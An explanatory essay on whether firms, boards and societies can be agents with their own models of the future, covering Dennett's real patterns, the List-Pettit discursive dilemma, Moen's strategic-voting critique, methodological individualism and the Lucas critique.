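# Groups and institutions as agents that model the future: does the idea explain anything beyond the members?

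## What does it mean to call a group a virtual machine that models the future?

When a business reporter writes that a company "expects demand to fall and is cutting output," several different facts could make the sentence true. Most of the managers might expect demand to fall. Perhaps only the chief executive expects it, and she has ordered the cut. Or nobody at the company may have an opinion about total demand. Instead, forty branches send in their order books, a spreadsheet in the planning department turns them into a forecast, and a rule the board adopted ten years ago lowers production whenever the forecast drops below a certain line. In that case, something in the company functions as an expectation, though no person holds it.

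Philosophers discuss such cases as group agency. A group agent has its own goals and representations and acts on them. Defenders apply the idea to firms, churches and states, and some writers extend it to insect colonies and ecosystems. In the boldest versions, the group is a pattern that runs on its members much as software runs on a computer. Sceptics reply that talk of what a company expects is shorthand. They think a careful description at the member level (the individual parts and their relations) leaves nothing to add at the group level (variables that belong to the whole).

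### Agents

In *Five elements of group agency*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) contrasts a sunflower with a simple robot. The sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, so in a loose sense it pursues a purpose, but it seems wrong to count it as an agent because it responds to little besides the sun's angle. The robot's single goal is to set bottles and cups upright on a table. To do this, it has to scan the table, register that an object is lying on its side, and adjust its approach and grip to the object's size, shape and distance. The scan changes the robot's internal state, which shapes what it does next. An agent, in this sense, is a system that has goals, forms representations of its surroundings, and acts on those representations to further its goals. The robot may misread the table in odd lighting or knock a glass off the edge, but it remains an agent so long as it does reliably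 well under normal conditions.

Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent by this standard. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in trouble in the water. They share a goal and achieve it, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child was stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what those particular helpful individuals would have come up with. A corporation or a club has procedures for deciding how to pursue its purposes as circumstances vary, so there is a fact, if a somewhat indeterminate one, about how it would revise its attitudes and what it would then do. Pettit adds that it must be disposed to do this reliably even when its personnel change. So the fall in output this quarter matters less to whether the company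 in the opening sentence is an agent than the fact that output would have risen if the order books had been full.

On Pettit's account, ant colonies and beehives also count as group agents, although their members play their parts more or less mechanically. A human group agent depends on the intentional acquiescence of its members, who know roughly what they are contributing to. This holds even when their only alternative to the job is starvation and their participation is in that sense involuntary. The comparison with software is weak in this one respect, because a computer doesn't need its transistors to agree to take part.

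Other definitions treat agency as a matter of degree. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, revised July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities that a system may have to a greater or lesser extent: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva ranks low on this list. It swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room also counts as an agent to some degree. Chai and Railton remark in a footnote that an organised group may be composed of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right. They define expectation as the capacity to combine representations with goals so as to put a value on each available action. Listing it separately is useful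 here because a system could be fairly good at registering the present but poor at expectation.

None of these conditions requires experience, so a group can be an agent in this sense without being conscious. A company surely feels nothing when demand collapses, but that doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

### Stances and patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how to tell whether a system has goals and representations starts with prediction. One can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, from the design of its program, or by asking what a player who wants to win would do in this position. The third method is the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. It works on people all the time. For example, we can predict that someone will duck when a brick is thrown at him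 without tracing the photons that reach his eyes.

It is a separate question whether such predictions describe anything real. In *True Believers*, Dennett set out two opposed views of what it is to have a belief. On the realist view, it is like having a virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can guess at with more or less success. On the other view, which he called interpretationism, it is more like having style. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes something in between. It describes a picture of 900 dots, ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, apart from some scattered printing errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer, the picture contains a pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the rule saves nothing and the pattern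 no longer exists.

Dennett then applies the test to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about their neighbours. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, and a working version would need on the order of ten trillion of them. If that computer played chess against itself, anyone who applied the rule cell by cell would predict its future perfectly, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Somebody who saw it as a chess player could look for White's best move and have a good guess in a minute. This method is faster but less reliable, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

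The observer partly decides how much error to accept in return for less work. Dennett's two gamblers, Jones and Brown, bet on the same noisy series of dots. Jones uses a crude rule, while Brown uses a laborious one that also captures much of what Jones treats as noise. Both get rich, and both patterns are real. Dennett also allows that two interpretations of one person might both predict well over the long run but disagree on crucial occasions, with no deeper fact to settle which was right. He does not accept every claimed pattern, though. People have made money from astrological patterns only by selling them, not by betting on them.

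Dennett's argument proves less about companies than it may seem to, because his criterion makes it easy to show that a group pattern is real but rather hard to show that anyone needs it. In the Game of Life, the alternative to the intentional stance is a list of cells, and almost any description is more efficient than that. For a company, the serious alternative is an account of what the directors want, what the sales staff believe and who takes orders from whom, which already applies the intentional stance to people. A group-level description might be vastly more efficient than a physical one but no more efficient than a paragraph about six directors.

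A second gap is that, according to Dennett, a system can behave as if it followed a rule without representing the rule, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. Selection or habit may have shaped the system to behave this way. For example, a firm might cut output just before every downturn because firms with other habits went bankrupt. The intentional stance would predict its behaviour well even if the firm contained no forecast.

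Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account commits one to and offers a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is well instantiated, a short program can do the interpreting. This seems the right worry about groups. Suppose an analyst claims that a company expected demand to fall. If the company opened a new plant, the analyst has to add that the plant was a bluff, and if it then hired two hundred people, that the bluff had to look convincing. Each addition makes the interpreting program longer.

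### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a system defined by its states and the rules for how they change. It runs on an underlying system and could run on a different one. For example, a video game written for a 1990s console will run unchanged on a modern laptop with an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The chips in the two devices have almost nothing in common, yet on both it can be true that the player has one life left and that losing it will end the game.

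Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, thinks that minds are related to brains in a similar way. Engineers know how to implement compilers and operating systems in hardware, and there is nothing mysterious about it. Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, extends this to minds and brains, and argues that a virtual machine can have causal powers of its own even though the physical machine beneath it is causally complete. (Whether a higher-level state can cause anything that the lower level does not already cause is disputed.) His 2007 slides, *Supervenience, Implementation and Virtual Machines*, distinguish a program from a running virtual machine. A program is a text that can sit on a disk for years doing nothing. The running machine exists only once a computer executes the program, and it has many parts that act on one another. Sloman thinks that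 a mind resembles the running machine. In a company, the articles of association are like the program and expect nothing, while the operating business is like the running machine.

A virtual machine can also run on another virtual machine, as the emulator shows. *Virtual Machines* (Scheutz, 2014) treats the relation of mind to body as one case of the general problem of implementing a virtual machine in other machines, virtual or physical. If minds are virtual machines, a company that ran on people would be one more layer. Such layers need not be mysterious. *What am I?* (Pollock, 2007) points out that a computer file "is not made of epiphenomenal ectoplasm", and compares the objects that a word processor handles to a statue, which depends on its lump of clay.

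The group level supervenes on the lower level, which means it cannot differ unless something at the lower level differs. If a board of nine votes to cut output, for example, the result cannot change from "carried" to "rejected" unless at least one director changes a vote. But the lower level may have to include more than people. In the company with the spreadsheet, a corrupted file could change the forecast without changing what any employee thinks.

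Multiple realisability means that many different arrangements of members can produce the same group-level state. Nine directors who each vote yes or no can vote in 512 ways, and in 256 of them the motion passes. An observer who wants to know what the factory will do next needs only the result. Dennett describes a similar case in *The intentional stance*, in which Martians with perfect physics watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and still miss an objective pattern in what he is doing. He would have placed the same order if he had dialled with the other hand.

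### Society as software

Sloman writes about the mind, while Joscha Bach, a computer scientist who founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, extends the comparison to whole societies. In a June 2025 interview, *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, Bach (2025) describes software as a causal pattern that keeps working when the parts beneath it are replaced. For example, a mind can recruit a new neuron when an old one dies, and money can move from coins to computer accounts. "And so society is also a software, you could say," he suggests tentatively. He compares a new government to a seed: a few people establish a way of interacting, and newcomers learn it.

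Bach defines agency as "the ability to control future states", meaning control tasks that go beyond chemical reactions in the present. He says that most agents in nature are collective, and that the larger agent becomes real to the degree that the smaller ones serve it and act coherently. His example is a household whose members decide to act as one. An individual member may then be replaceable by something else that fills the same role. He also says that society is not very coherent at the moment, so by his standard some societies may be only weakly agents. He doesn't explain how to measure coherence.

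Bach speaks of software, not a "virtual machine", but by software he means a causal pattern in operation, which is closer to Sloman's running machine than to a program's text. The step from control to foresight is weaker. A thermostat controls a room's future temperature but measures only the present one, so control doesn't require foresight. Bach mentions expectations when he describes what holds a society together, but individuals have these expectations of one another. He also calls humanity "a collective modeling system of reality" because language lets people share concepts, but that could be true even if every model were in somebody's head.

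Bach hypothesises that organisms need consciousness to become coherent agents, but not to carry out behaviour, since a sleepwalker can make dinner. If he is right, this would explain how some agents come about, but Pettit's definition would still not require a company to be conscious.

### Three claims

A system's model of the future is an internal state that carries information about what will or would happen and that the system uses to choose its actions. The idea that a group is a virtual machine that models the future consists of three claims.

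1. The pattern survives a change of members.
2. The group has a model of the future, and that model guides what the group does.
3. Citing the pattern explains or predicts something that an account of the members does not.

People who argue about group agency often move from one of these claims to another, which is a mistake because each can be false while others are true. A traffic jam persists as drivers leave at the front and others join at the back, and its length is a far more useful guide to arrival times than a list of drivers and their intentions. But a traffic jam has no model of anything. Now take two partners who run a shop, order stock using a careful written sales forecast, and would close the business if either of them retired. If the forecast counts as the shop's own, the shop has a model of the future that guides its purchases, but it could not survive a change of members.

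The awkward case for defenders of group agency is a firm whose forecast is whatever the current head of planning believes. Different people hold the post over time, but the forecast always determines output. Even if the firm has a model of the future, one can predict everything it does by asking the head of planning what she thinks and knowing that the factory follows her instructions. Methodological individualists, who hold that social events should be explained through the beliefs, aims and actions of individuals, can therefore accept the first two claims about this firm without giving up their view.

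Each claim needs different evidence. Records of staff turnover bear on whether a group survives changes in its members. To show that a group has a model of the future, one has to find the state that carries the information and show that changing it changes what the group does. The hard part is showing that the state belongs to the group. The claim about explanation holds only if the group-level account explains more than the best account anyone can write of the members, including their relations, their instructions and the spreadsheet.

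## Can a group hold a judgement that its members reject?

A firm that follows its head of planning is a weak case for group agency. Defenders of the idea need a case where the group's judgement is not that of whoever is in charge, or even of most members, and committee voting provides one.

### Three directors and a plant

A company's board has agreed to build a new plant if and only if demand will rise (p) and the plant can be ready in time (q). Director A believes both p and q. B expects demand to rise but thinks the plant will be late. C thinks the plant can be ready in time but expects flat demand.

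| | Demand will rise (p) | Ready in time (q) | Build the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the board would accept both conditions for building and then refuse to build. A different pair of directors makes up each majority. A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and only A accepts both.

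Now suppose the board adds a third condition, that the company can borrow the money cheaply (r), and only A doubts it.

| | p | q | r | Build the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, and all three directors think the company should not build.

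Pettit worked on this problem with Christian List, a theorist of collective decisions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace it to legal scholars who study courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. In a court of three, one majority can find that the contract was valid and another that the defendant breached it, even though two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

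A board can't avoid the dilemma by taking the questions at separate meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes bear on that decision even if most members dislike what they imply. Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group with declared purposes will eventually face the dilemma, and that it has to make its judgements consistent at the level of the group.

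### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps majority voting is just a crude method and a cleverer one would do better. List and Pettit proved that a large family of methods fails in the same way. Take any procedure that turns the members' judgements on some linked propositions into judgements for the group. The propositions must include at least p, q, "both p and q", and the denial of "both p and q". List and Pettit ask that the procedure treat members and propositions as follows:

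- Universal domain: the procedure works whatever the members happen to think, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A further condition is that the group's judgements be rational in the same sense as the members'. The group must accept each proposition or its denial (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows from what it accepts (deductive closure). No procedure for two or more people meets all these conditions.

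The first board shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the board must treat propositions with equal support alike. On that board, p and q have two supporters each, and so does the denial of "both p and q", which B and C support. The board must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it accepts p and q while denying that both hold. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "both p and q", which implies p, although it has rejected p. The proof extends to larger boards with an odd number of directors by adding pairs whose judgements cancel out. Boards with an even number fail even more easily, because half the directors may accept "both p and q" while the other half deny it.

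The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule, or to a rule by which the smaller side wins. The condition most open to doubt is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves describe as demanding. It requires the board to settle "we should build" exactly as it settles "demand will rise", which is odd when the first depends on the second. Later work has turned to other conditions. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) starts from established results about which sets of propositions a group can judge consistently if, among other conditions, no single member may dictate the outcome.

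### Ways out

Real boards do reach coherent decisions, so they must give up one of the conditions. Universal domain is the one to drop if the members can be lined up so that, on each proposition, all who accept it stand to one side of all who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the judgements of the person in the middle, which are consistent because that person is. The first board's members can't be lined up this way. If A is in the middle, the only supporter of building stands between its two opponents. If B is in the middle, B disagrees with both of the others about q, and if C is in the middle, C disagrees with both about p. Discussion may lead a group's members to judgements that fit the pattern, but nothing guarantees that it will.

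A group can also give up anonymity and let one person settle conflicts. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors this sort of authority, subject to appeal and, in the last resort, to a shareholder revolt. But if one person settles everything, the group's judgement is just that person's judgement, as with the head of planning.

A group that gives up completeness sometimes has no view. If it considers k propositions, counting each proposition and its denial as one, it can stay consistent by accepting only what a majority of more than (k−1)/k supports. Fewer than one member in k then dissents from any accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them. Because that member's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. For p, q and "both p and q" the threshold is more than two-thirds, which on a board of three means unanimity. The board would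 then have no opinion about demand, the deadline or the plant. List and Pettit remark that most groups run this way would be "in a state of suspended animation".

The remaining option is to give up systematicity, which List and Pettit think is the most promising route. Under the premise-based procedure, the board votes only on the conditions and accepts whatever follows from the results. The first board therefore builds a plant that two of its three directors oppose, and the second builds one that all of them oppose. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the board votes only on whether to build. Neither board builds, but the vote does not settle which condition the board thinks is unmet. A board could also look for the consistent set of answers that requires changing the fewest of its directors' answers, but on the first board three sets tie at four changes each.

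None of these procedures is neutral, because someone has to decide which propositions count as premises. B might be more certain that the plant is a bad idea than she is about demand or the builders, and so infer that one of the conditions must be false. List and Pettit concede that one person's premise may be another's conclusion and that a group will not always agree on the order.

### What the group's judgement depends on

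A second company might have one director who accepts p and q, and two who expect flat demand but trust the builders. The directors would vote two to one against building, as on the first board. But here p also fails by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure this company does not build and the first one does. Someone who knew only how the directors would vote on building could not tell the two companies apart.

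For this reason List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a group's judgements must depend on its members' judgements "set-wise" and not "proposition-wise", meaning that the group's judgement on one proposition can depend on what its members think about others. Under a fixed procedure, the directors' judgements still determine the board's judgement about the plant, but it may change because one director has changed her mind about demand.

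This is enough to refute the simplest sceptical account, on which "the company thinks it should build" is an indirect way of reporting what its members think about building. On the board with three conditions, no member thinks the company should build.

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) defends group-agent realism, the view that some groups are agents in their own right, with attitudes irreducible to those of their members, and that explanations of social life must refer to these agents. A group may believe something that few of its members believe, and its belief in one proposition may depend on their attitudes to others. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that this doesn't show that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about the members or impossible to predict from them.

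The directors' case supports this. Anyone who knows their six answers on p and q, and the procedure, can quickly work out what the board will decide. The three answers on building aren't enough to work it out, but no careful individualist would claim they were. With four thousand employees and two hundred conditions, a group-level summary would save a lot of work, as Dennett's patterns do, but that doesn't show that the members' judgements leave anything undetermined.

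Realists can reply that the six answers don't determine the outcome without the procedure, and the procedure is a feature of the board. The same answers lead to a plant under one procedure and no plant under the other. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen concludes that we must accept explanations that cite the intentional states of groups. Her premise is right, but her conclusion seems too strong, since one could explain the different outcomes by citing the procedure and the votes without calling anything a belief.

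### Joint commitment and interpretation

Some defenders of group agency don't rely on the dilemma. Peter French, for instance, located a company's intentions in its internal decision structure. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Each member has to speak and act, in the relevant settings, as part of a single believer would, and no member can cancel the commitment alone. On this view a group can hold a belief that every member privately doubts, and the belief need not come from a voting rule. If the board has jointly committed to the view that demand will rise, and C tells a customer "we expect a flat year", her colleagues are entitled to complain that she has broken the commitment, even if they share her doubts.

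Gilbert's account explains that entitlement, which has nothing to do with the arithmetic of votes. It fits a board or a reading group better than the company whose forecast comes out of a spreadsheet, since the staff there may never have committed themselves to any view about total demand. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* distinguishes the two kinds of case. Dance partners or co-authors share an attitude and act on it together, whereas a bureaucracy may have attitudes quite unlike those of the people in it. The paper's main example is Kira, a composite of several real people, who is an administrator in a university's diversity office. After racist graffiti appears on campus, the university issues a statement of its "position" and makes small cuts to appease hostile legislators, and Kira can't recognise her own values in either.

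Tollefsen bases her view on interpretation, applying Dennett's intentional stance to organisations. In *Groups as Agents* she also argues that certain groups should be held morally accountable. Her interpretive approach easily covers the spreadsheet company, but it has the same weakness as Dennett's criterion when the competing explanation is a good account of the directors.

### Directors who vote to win

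So far we have assumed that the directors vote as they believe. Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, thinks the whole case for realism depends on this assumption. He is an eliminativist, meaning that he regards talk of group agency as at most metaphorical shorthand.

The argument in *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) applies to the first board. B thinks the plant will be late and doesn't want it. If everyone votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, the company will build, so B votes against p, although she believes it. Only A now supports p, so it is rejected by two votes to one, which blocks the plant. (C could do the same by voting against q.) The company doesn't build because B opposed the plant and knew how the board would use her vote. An observer who treated the board as a single reasoner would instead conclude that it declined to build because it doubted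 demand, although two of the three directors expect demand to rise.

The result is even more fragile when the board votes on three conditions. All three directors then oppose the plant, and any one of them can stop it by changing a single honest yes to a no. The most striking example of a judgement that nobody holds is therefore the least likely to occur when the directors can foresee the result of their votes.

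Moen generalises by asking whether the members care mostly about the conclusion or mostly about the premises. If B and C care mostly about the conclusion, the company doesn't build under either procedure, because they vote down the premises when the vote is on the premises. If they care mostly about the premises, Moen argues, the company builds under either procedure. The members' preferences then settle the outcome, and the group's supposed autonomy disappears. The argument is convincing for members who care mostly about the conclusion. For members who care mostly about the premises, it requires B, under the conclusion-based procedure, to vote for a plant that she expects to open late so that the board will be on record as expecting demand to rise. Somebody on a tenure committee, Moen's own example, might vote like that, but few directors would spend the company's money this way.

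Strategic votes can also make a group believe something false. Suppose that all three directors expect demand to rise, but B and C think the plant will be late. Neither is sure how the other will vote, so to be safe each votes against both conditions. The board now officially denies that demand will rise, though every director thinks it will. In Moen's version, a political party denies that greenhouse gases cause global warming, though all three members believe they do, because two of them want to block a climate policy. We expect an agent's beliefs to follow its evidence, and we can usually explain a person's error by poor light or missing information. Here the evidence was plain to every director, and the board's error makes sense only in light of what B and C were trying to do.

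In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) adds that whoever sets the agenda can change the outcome. If B chairs the first board, the plan fails when she puts only the question of building to a vote, but passes when she puts the conditions to a vote and lets the decision follow from them. Moen then argues from parsimony that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit often compare individuals in a group to neurons in a brain, and Moen replies that neurons do not behave strategically. He allows that a group agent may be a useful fiction, as when scholars of international relations model a country as wanting to cut its defence budget.

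List and Pettit knew about strategic voting, and *Group Agency* suggests choosing a procedure to suit what the members care about, or persuading them to care about something else. Moen replies that the members' preferences would still decide the outcome. More ambitiously, the book suggests an ethos in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. According to Moen, this works only if members know one another's sincere views, want one another's approval, and give that approval for honesty. He doubts the last condition in particular, since a majority that gets the result it wanted has little reason to criticise anyone for voting strategically.

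Pettit also favours a looser method, in which members vote, notice that the results conflict, and discuss which judgement to give up before they vote again. List and Pettit describe the members doing this as parts of a group mind reflecting on its own attitudes. Moen seems right that this description adds nothing to the explanation. The members do the reasoning, individually and in conversation, and an account of their discussion explains the result.

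His argument has gaps. A theorem shows that nearly every procedure short of dictatorship can be manipulated, meaning that some voter in some situation could gain by misreporting. But whether members do misreport depends on what they want and know, and Moen's cases, like List and Pettit's, are invented. In the 2021 article he grants that if members simply preferred honesty, the outcome would depend on the procedure and the group would control its own attitudes, much as realists claim. In the 2023 article he treats even honest votes as evidence of control by individuals. He argues that B and C could have voted otherwise, so if they let the plan pass they must have cared more about the premises. But B may just have answered the question in front of her, and Moen's reading makes his thesis very hard to test, because any vote would confirm it.

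Manipulating the result is also harder when different people judge different conditions. In a large company, the sales staff estimate demand, engineers estimate the completion date, and a standing rule combines the two estimates to decide whether to build. Some engineers who dislike the project surely pad their estimates, but they may not know the sales figures or how close the decision is. Most of their colleagues may have no view about whether to build. The company may therefore reach a judgement that no member has accepted or rejected, because none has considered it.

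Finally, Moen accepts that strategic voting leaves the group with consistent judgements. After B's strategic vote, the board still has an official view about demand, and the company may order materials and hire staff based on it. His objection casts doubt on whether citing that view explains more than an account of the members does, but much less on whether the board has the view. The account of the members also has to mention the procedure, because B's vote against p makes sense only on a board that derives its decisions from premises. Moen describes such procedures as parts of the members' social environment.

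### People in roles

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, starts from what groups do. Gab, in *Institutions, Roles, and Agency*, paraphrases his view as the claim that a group agent is a group of agents, and places it among theories on which an institution acts when its members carry out the tasks of their roles. For example, when the company builds a plant, directors vote, a secretary records the result, an authorised officer signs a contract and a foreman hires a crew. Each of them acts because of a position that the others recognise. On this view, the members built the plant by acting in these connected roles, and no further agent was involved.

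This analysis still works when officers change, because a new officer can sign as validly as the old one, and it doesn't depend on anybody being devious. Gab accepts the general approach but thinks such theories explain too little about how people relate to their roles. He treats acting in a role as a kind of perspective-taking. A director may ask what a director of this company ought to conclude from the conditions the board has accepted, and answer "build", while personally thinking the plant is a mistake.

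If so, the unanimous rejection on the board with three conditions looks less paradoxical. The directors reject the plant as individuals and accept it as the result of a procedure they have agreed to follow, so the episode can be described without a group mind. Realists may still ask who holds the judgement that the foreman and the officer act on, since nobody believes it. The role theorist can answer that people often act on a decision without believing it was correct, as a clerk does when he enforces a rule he would have voted against. The two sides disagree about whether a description that relies on offices, procedures and official decisions is still a description of individuals, though they can agree about what everyone in the company did and why.

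## Must social events be explained through individuals?

Social scientists face the same disagreement about what counts as a description of individuals whenever they decide how much an explanation must say about individuals. Methodological individualists think that a historian who explains an army's defeat by its lack of fuel must also say what the officers and soldiers believed and did. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase "methodological individualism" in 1908, and the sociologist Max Weber worked out the doctrine. According to the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel, the dispute was especially lively around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s.

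### Three theses about individuals

Individualists have defended at least three theses, often without separating them.

1. Only individuals and their relations exist. An army is nothing more than soldiers who stand in certain relations to one another.
2. Facts about individuals fix the social facts. If an army has surrendered, it could not have held out unless some individual had thought or acted differently.
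3. A good explanation of a social event must cite individuals.

The historian can accept the first two and reject the third. She may think that without fuel, the army would have lost no matter who its officers were or what they believed.

Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, accepts as truisms that groups consist of people and that institutions consist of people plus rules and roles, but he denies that anything about explanation follows from them. He also rejects the view that institutions are fictions, because every statement about an army would then be false, or neither true nor false. Individuals are not always easier to observe than institutions. For example, anyone can watch a court's procedure, but the motives of the accused may stay hidden.

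*Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, by Levine, Sober and Wright, sorts the positions by what each allows in an explanation. Atomists allow only individuals, while methodological individualists also allow the relations between them. Anti-reductionists add properties of groups, which they think can't always be replaced by facts about individuals and their relations. Radical holists give relations among individuals no explanatory role. Individualists tend to argue against the extreme of radical holism, and their opponents against the extreme of atomism. Hardly anyone who cites a company's forecast to explain its output thinks the staff are irrelevant.

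### Why individualists look for people

Weber held that sociologists must treat bodies such as companies solely as the results and organised forms of what particular people do, because only people act in ways we can understand from their own point of view. He didn't object to saying that a company makes plans or suffers losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* illustrates his notion of action with a cough, which is mere behaviour, and the apology that follows, which is an action because the person has a reason for it. Weber thought we don't really understand larger events until we know the reasons of the people who take part in them.

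This argument depends on the premise that only individuals have reasons, which List and Pettit deny. A defender of group agency could accept Weber's account of understanding and add that we understand a company's decision to cut output by finding the company's reason for it. So anyone who uses the argument against group agents is assuming the conclusion.

The economist Friedrich Hayek applied Weber's idea to prices. Someone might notice that the price of wheat moves with the date of the first frost without knowing why. The correlation makes sense once we see that an early frost shrinks the harvest, so suppliers compete less for buyers and buyers compete more for grain. Hayek also stressed that people may produce an outcome none of them intended. One person walks through a wood by the easiest route and tramples the undergrowth, which makes the same route a little easier for the next person,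 and eventually a path forms. Hayek thought that economists who talk only about the inflation rate or the unemployment rate forget that most people respond to the prices in front of them, and so overestimate how well a government can steer the economy.

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, also wanted explanations to appeal to the decisions and attitudes of individuals, but he gave up Weber's reason for this. He thought the social sciences look for causes and test predictions just as physics does, with no special role for understanding. That leaves it unclear why a cause should have to be a person's action. Popper's student J. W. N. Watkins conceded that one can explain inflation by full employment, but called this a "half-way" explanation. A "rock-bottom" explanation would derive the inflation from the beliefs, dispositions, resources and relations of individuals, who could remain anonymous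 and typical. But a half-way explanation that is true and good enough for its purpose isn't defective just because someone could give a deeper one.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, gave a better reason in the 1980s for explaining social events through individuals. Some Marxists claimed that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers to hold wages down. Elster asked what any single capitalist would gain by doing this. She would have to stop hiring while another worker would still add to her profit, and most of the benefit of lower wages would go to her rivals. Each employer therefore does better by hiring, even if employers as a class do worse. These Marxists had assigned a purpose to a class without asking whether anyone had an incentive to carry it out.

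G. A. Cohen replied to Elster that the mechanism behind such an explanation could be supplied later, either through people's intentions or through a process of selection like Darwin's. If firms with a certain habit survive and others go bankrupt, the habit spreads even if nobody intended it. Elster's objection is strong against explanations that supply no mechanism, but selection among firms is a mechanism, and an account of it needn't mention what any individual wanted.

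### Coleman's diagram

The sociologist James Coleman drew the individualist's demand as a diagram with two corners at the top, for the society, and two at the bottom, for its members. In the case of wheat, the corners are:

- Macro condition (top left): the national harvest is small.
- Individual situation (bottom left): each miller finds fewer farmers with grain to sell.
- Individual action (bottom right): each miller offers more for what there is, and farmers hold out for the best offer.
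- Macro outcome (top right): the price of wheat rises.

An arrow along the top of the diagram would link the small harvest directly to the high price. Coleman wanted social scientists to follow three other arrows instead: down from the harvest to the miller's situation, across to what the miller does, and up to the price.

The last step is the hardest, because the outcome is rarely just the sum of individual actions. Suppose the government has capped the price of wheat. The same millers want the grain just as much, but now the official price doesn't move, and there are queues and empty warehouses. How the actions combine depends on the rules of the market, just as the outcome on the board with three directors depended on the procedure. Gehring and Marx (2023), in *Group Actors*, point out that Coleman himself regarded such outcomes as emergent, meaning that they come from social organisation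 and not simply from a sum of individual attitudes or behaviour. So his diagram requires an explanation to go through individuals, but the explanation can still include institutions.

### When people adapt

The strongest practical argument for explaining social events through individuals comes from economics. In the 1960s many economists believed that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation, because past data showed the two moving in opposite directions, a relation they called the Phillips curve. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such relations may stop holding as soon as a government changes its policy, because the new policy changes the behaviour that produced them.

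Consider an invented economy in which employers and workers fix wages a year ahead, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages buy less than the workers had planned, labour is cheap for employers, and they hire more people. Unemployment therefore depends on the surprise:

unemployment = 6 − ½ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
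|---|---|---|---|
| Past year with stable prices | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Typical past year | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Past year with a boom | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| First year of the new policy | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Later years of the new policy | 6% | 6% | 6% |

An economist who has only data from past years can fit a line to it in which unemployment equals 7 minus half of inflation. The line fits perfectly and predicts that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 4%. The government adopts that inflation target, and unemployment falls to 4% in the first year. Then workers notice that prices keep rising by 6% and ask for wages to match, so unemployment returns to 6%. Inflation of 10% would bring it down to 4% again, but only until people expected 10%. If workers had known about the new policy and believed in it from the start, unemployment would not have fallen even in the first year.

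Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) describe the general mechanism. People who look ahead base their decisions partly on forecasts of what policymakers will do, so when policymakers visibly change their rule, both the forecasts and the decisions should change. Moen's strategic directors do much the same on a small scale when they vote differently after the board changes its procedure. On Coleman's diagram, the relationship shown by the top arrow no longer holds because the people at the bottom now expect something else.

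How often this happens is an empirical question. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, changed its policy to bring inflation down. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that the change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it directly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. So one group-level regularity seems to have survived the new policy for a couple of years while another did not, perhaps because bond traders adjust to the central bank faster than wage negotiators do.

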